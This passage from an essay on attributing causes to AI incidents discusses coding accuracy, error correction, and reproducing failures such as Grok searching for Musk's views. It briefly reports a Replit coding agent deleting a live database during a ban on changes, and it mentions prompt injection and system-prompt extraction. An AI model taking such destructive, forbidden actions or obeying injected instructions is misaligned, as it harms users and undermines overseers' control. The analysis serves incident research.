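Lambros and Wilson similarly found that the accuracy of their models' labels depended on how clearly each risk's definition distinguished it from similar risks. The label for exposing a system's hidden instructions was right only 31% of the time. Attackers often expose those instructions in order to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can involve both. People can also struggle with unclear boundaries. Popchanovska and colleagues found substantial overall agreement between two people coding how organisations had responded to AI incidents, but a kappa of only 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest.

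The main objection is that a distinctive sign in an AI incident often shows what the system did but not why. A relative who reports that a car hit someone has named the underlying cause of death. But a judge who discovers that a cited case does not exist has found a hallucination and still doesn't know whether it came from the model's training, its settings or a failed search. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives a similar example, in which the AIID attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", roughly meaning skewed data. With more information, investigators might learn whether the bias came from the developer's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

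Coders should therefore recognise distinctive behaviour more accurately than vague behaviour. They will identify technical causes more accurately only when the fault itself is visible, as when someone publishes the email containing the hidden instructions that an agent followed.

### Totals need a known pattern of errors

For AI incidents too, corrected totals for each cause can be more accurate than the causes assigned to individual incidents, provided that each cause has its own pattern of labels in the misclassification matrix. Pramanik and colleagues add that checking whether a coder makes the same errors in new data requires reference causes for those data, and that the errors must also stay the same over time.

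The correction cannot separate causes that produce identical reports. If invented figures and outdated documents lead to the same reports, their rows in the matrix will be equal, so an analyst can estimate only their combined share. A regulator would learn how often chatbots state false policies, but not whether to demand better models or better document management.

Uncorrected totals could still be accurate if the errors cancel out, but an analyst can't know that they have without knowing the true totals.

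Lambros and Wilson corrected their counts for measured errors. They had no such measurements for news-style incidents, so they started by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely for those incidents. For three risks, they could not estimate how many true cases the models had missed, and the final ranking used only a vote by practitioners.

An analyst without a confusion matrix can still report a range, which is less precise than a single figure but easier to defend. Suppose a coder attributes 50% of incidents to model errors. If *a* is the share of true model errors that the coder labels correctly, and *b* is the share of other incidents that the coder mislabels as model errors, the true share is (0.50 − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). If the analyst can defend only a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for *a* and 0.2 to 0.4 for *b*, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

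### Explanations that coders pass on

Physicians scored higher when families could repeat a hospital's diagnosis. Incident coders should likewise score higher when a news story contains a company's explanation, assuming that someone with access to the system supplied the explanation and the coder copied it.

The explanation for an incident may also change. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that before Anthropic published its findings, its executives attributed the complaints to changes meant to reduce delays and respond to feedback about usage. Two equally skilled coders could therefore have named different causes if one had read the news a week earlier.

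Copying companies' explanations could make coders less accurate, because a company has more reason than a hospital to give a convenient explanation. A test might not reveal this. Suppose researchers take their reference causes from company post-mortems, and the companies are right about 70 of 100 incidents. A coder who copies the companies' explanations from the news will score 100% but be right about only 70% of the incidents. Verbal autopsy tests have a milder form of this problem when the family and the reference rely on the same hospital.

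### Why the 45% does not transfer

The physicians' CCC of 45% was an average over 34 causes of adult death, based on interviews that included medical information. With that many causes, it means they recognised about 46% of deaths from the average cause. A coder who recognised 46% of incidents from the average cause on a list of six would have a CCC of only 35%. The percentage recognised would also change with the list.

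The mix of causes matters as well. Suppose a coder recognises 80% of incidents with distinctive causes and 20% of the others.

| Share of incidents with distinctive causes | Incidents coded correctly |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 80% | 68% |

Nobody knows which row better describes AI incidents, or how many articles contain the equivalent of a doctor's diagnosis, which accounted for the difference between 45% and 30% for the physicians. Even within verbal autopsy, error rates differ between countries.

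The 45% is less general than results from AI research can make it look. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models full transcripts of tasks that teams of AI agents had failed, and asked for the earliest step that had caused the failure. The best models found it in 52% of short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. These figures are on either side of 45%, but finding the faulty step in a complete record is a different task from naming the type of fault behind a news story.

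These scores are not an upper limit for readers either. One small model, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of the short transcripts. A simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations found the right step in 48%. The model had evidently processed useful information that its answers did not reflect. A reader can therefore score low by failing to use evidence that was available.

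The answer key may also be wrong. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 transcripts from the same collection and considered the official answer uncertain for 14. GPT-5, now an old model, matched the official answer in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had tried several plans that each failed at a different point, so even a complete record contained no single faulty step to find.

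### Where AI incidents are harder

Journalists have no standard questionnaire, and some of the details they leave out matter especially for software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that every incident report give the exact versions of the model and the system around it, along with settings such as how much randomness the model used. An article that mentions only "the company's chatbot" could refer to any of several versions with different faults.

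AI systems also change faster than most diseases. Pneumonia has caused cough and fever for decades, while a software update can remove one fault and introduce another overnight. Paeth and colleagues point out that a long-running incident may involve several versions of a system, each with different methods and sources of failure. They give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm entered the process, so a coder cannot easily tell which version to examine.

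Error rates also go out of date as AI systems change. If collecting 300 explained incidents takes about five years, most of the systems in the earliest cases may be gone before the matrix is ready. Newer systems may fail in ways that produce different reports, or for reasons not on the original list.

The best counterargument is that many faults lie outside the model and change more slowly. An operator can load the wrong file or give a program too much access whichever model is in use. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, supports this. It found that 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker. In these, an agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Error rates for faults outside the model might remain useful for years, while those for faults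 inside it probably would not.

Accuracy can also suffer when informants have a stake in the explanation. A relative may conceal a suicide or an HIV diagnosis but rarely risks being sued over the death, whereas a company may be sued over an AI incident. Researchers do not yet have enough reference cases to estimate how often companies' explanations are wrong.

### Reproducing a failure from outside

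An outsider can sometimes make an AI failure happen again, which is a great advantage over investigating a death. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying $22.50 for access and asking Grok to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On the first attempt, Grok's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject.

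Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and found no instruction from xAI to follow Musk's views, which had been the obvious explanation. The prompt called for sources that represented all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok had information about who built it and who owned the company, and so turned to Musk's views when asked for its own opinion.

A small change in wording helped to test this guess. At another user's suggestion, Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, so the question no longer asked for Grok's own view. Grok then ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Four days after Willison's post, xAI gave essentially the same explanation and added an instruction for Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

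This is good evidence, with some weaknesses. Willison describes only one run of each question, and for another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and gave the opposite answer. A model may also leave out parts of its system prompt when reciting it. xAI could check its own system, but it had probably seen the outside explanations by then, so its agreement with them was not fully independent.

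Grok was also unusually easy to test, because anyone could buy access and read a version of its reasoning. Outsiders could not test a hospital's sepsis tool or the name reader at Glendale this way.

Having many users also helps. The Decoder reports that several people reproduced the behaviour, and that Grok also searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and the First Amendment. If a fault appears in 5% of conversations, one person who tries ten times has a 40% chance of seeing it. If 100 people each try once, the chance that at least one sees it is over 99%. Anthropic says that feedback from users and the specific, reproducible examples they posted allowed it to find the faults in Claude Code. The AIID calls repeated failures "variants". According to Paeth and colleagues, these involve the same system, the same causes and similar harms. But an editor who sees only similar harms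 may group failures whose causes differ.

Documents may also surface later, as they did for Claude Code. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered eligible for testing, only 29 relied on news alone. The rest had a more detailed source, such as a post-mortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. These incidents all involved AI agents, which security researchers follow closely, so other AI failures may leave fewer documents.

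### Rebuilding the circumstances

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect 253 reported incidents and compare each record with the most detailed source available. They corrected 76 records, usually to fix a number, a date or a model's name. Sources contradicted another two, including a story that an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster investigated and blamed on human error.

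The team then built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents, each with a matched control that lacked only the cause named in the report. They measured the cause's effect as a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm | cause present) − P(harm | cause removed)

One replication concerned a coding agent made by Replit that had deleted a customer's live database during a ban on changes. In the rebuilt version, the software's tests used the live database, and in the control they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions where the tests used it and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the replications, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the blamed cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. The harm occurred at least once in 89% of replications.

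The low figure for the controls is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues designed each control so that even a reckless agent could not cause the harm. An agent whose tests use a temporary database cannot wipe the live one, whether it is careless, confused or malicious. The comparison confirms that the shared database made the harm possible, but it cannot show why the agent ran the dangerous command.

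In another of their experiments, adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. This suggests that the agents had mostly failed to recognise the danger, since a warning would have had less effect if they had recognised it and gone ahead anyway.

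A successful replication shows that a cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident. The team built each replication from public sources, so it will lack any second fault that those sources don't mention. A replication built to test a rival explanation might also succeed.

People who have a system's logs face a version of this problem too. Ma and colleagues took failed tasks, changed an instruction or plan at the suspected point of failure, and ran the system again from there. This repaired 18% to 49% of the failures, depending on the type of task. On the harder tasks, it confirmed or refuted only 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. They also found that several different changes could each repair the same failure, so a repair identifies one change that would have prevented the failure, but there may be others.

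### When the system has changed or gone

Reproducing a failure works best before the company responds to it. The Decoder reported xAI's announcement that Grok 4 had stopped looking up Musk's views. Someone who repeated Willison's question after that and saw no search for Musk could not tell whether the fix had worked, the behaviour had always been occasional or the early reports had been wrong, so Willison's saved transcript is now better evidence of the original behaviour than a new test.

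Even on an unchanged system, a few runs without a fault prove little. If the fault does not appear in *n* independent runs, an approximate 95% upper limit on its rate per run is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84).

| Runs without the fault | The fault could still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% of runs |
| 30 | 11% of runs |
| 300 | 1.3% of runs |

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations could harm thousands of people and would still pass 30 tests in a row about 74% of the time.

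If the developer has changed only the system prompt, an outsider may be able to restore the old one, provided it is public and the developer still offers the same model without a fixed prompt. Running the model with both prompts would then be a good test of whether the prompt caused the fault. If the developer has withdrawn the model, outsiders can only test similar ones. The replications by Wang and colleagues used current models for this reason among others, and they reveal more about those models than about the ones in the original incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that a faithful reconstruction may require the same model version and runtime environment, which usually means the developer's cooperation.

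Anyone trying to establish a cause from outside should therefore test early and repeatedly, and keep the full outputs with their dates and version numbers. They should also alter the question at least once, as Willison did, because reproducing a failure confirms that it happens but does not distinguish between its possible causes.

### What an analyst may report

The strength of an analyst's conclusion should depend on the evidence. The examples below again use the chatbot that gave the wrong limit for returning a coat.

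| Evidence | What the analyst may report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of what happened, without tests or records | The behaviour, who described it, and "cause undetermined" | "A customer says the chatbot gave a 60-day limit. The shop's policy is 30 days." |
| Signs or outside tests that fit some causes better than others | Candidate causes with probabilities, including "something else" | "Outdated document, about 70%; invented figure, about 20%; something else, about 10%" |
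| An independent finding from the records, or a published test that rules out the rival causes | A single cause, or a named combination | "The search software supplied an old policy document." |

Even a report that only describes behaviour needs care, because a wrong date or model name can lead a later investigator to examine the wrong version of a system. Wang and colleagues corrected 30% of their records. Glendale belongs in this row for now.

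The probabilities in the second row come from the earlier example, in which the chatbot repeated the same wrong limit three times. That made an outdated document three times as likely as an invented figure, and the analyst then set aside 10% for causes nobody had thought of. But the calculation assumed that invention causes 60% of such errors, a share no one has measured. Where the starting shares are unknown, the analyst should report a range. For example, if a sign is three times as likely under one cause as under its only rival, and the cause's starting share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, its probability after the sign is between 43% and 92%. With a range that wide, it would be safer to list both causes without ranking them.

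The labels "known" and "potential" from Pittaras and McGregor are a good start, but "potential" can cover both a 55% and a 90% chance. A number is more useful to readers, and researchers can eventually check it. If an analyst gives 70% to each of 50 causes, about 35 should turn out right. Reserving "known" for the last row of the table would also be sensible.

A company's explanation should be attributed to the company unless someone independent has confirmed it. Before xAI commented, Willison's tests supported several candidate causes for Grok's searches, with one clearly more likely than the others. After xAI issued a statement and changed the prompt, an analyst could reasonably call that one the probable cause, while noting that xAI published no test of it. For incidents with several faults, "a cause" is more accurate than "the cause".

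Analysts who count causes across incidents should add up the probabilities of each cause instead of counting only the most likely cause of each incident. Suppose ten incidents each have a 70% chance of being caused by an outdated document, a 20% chance of being caused by an invented figure and a 10% chance of being caused by something else. Counting only the most likely cause attributes all ten to outdated documents, while adding the probabilities gives seven for outdated documents, two for invented figures and one for something else. The second set of totals is better only if the probabilities are about right, so analysts should publish the probabilities for each incident and revise the totals when a cause is confirmed.
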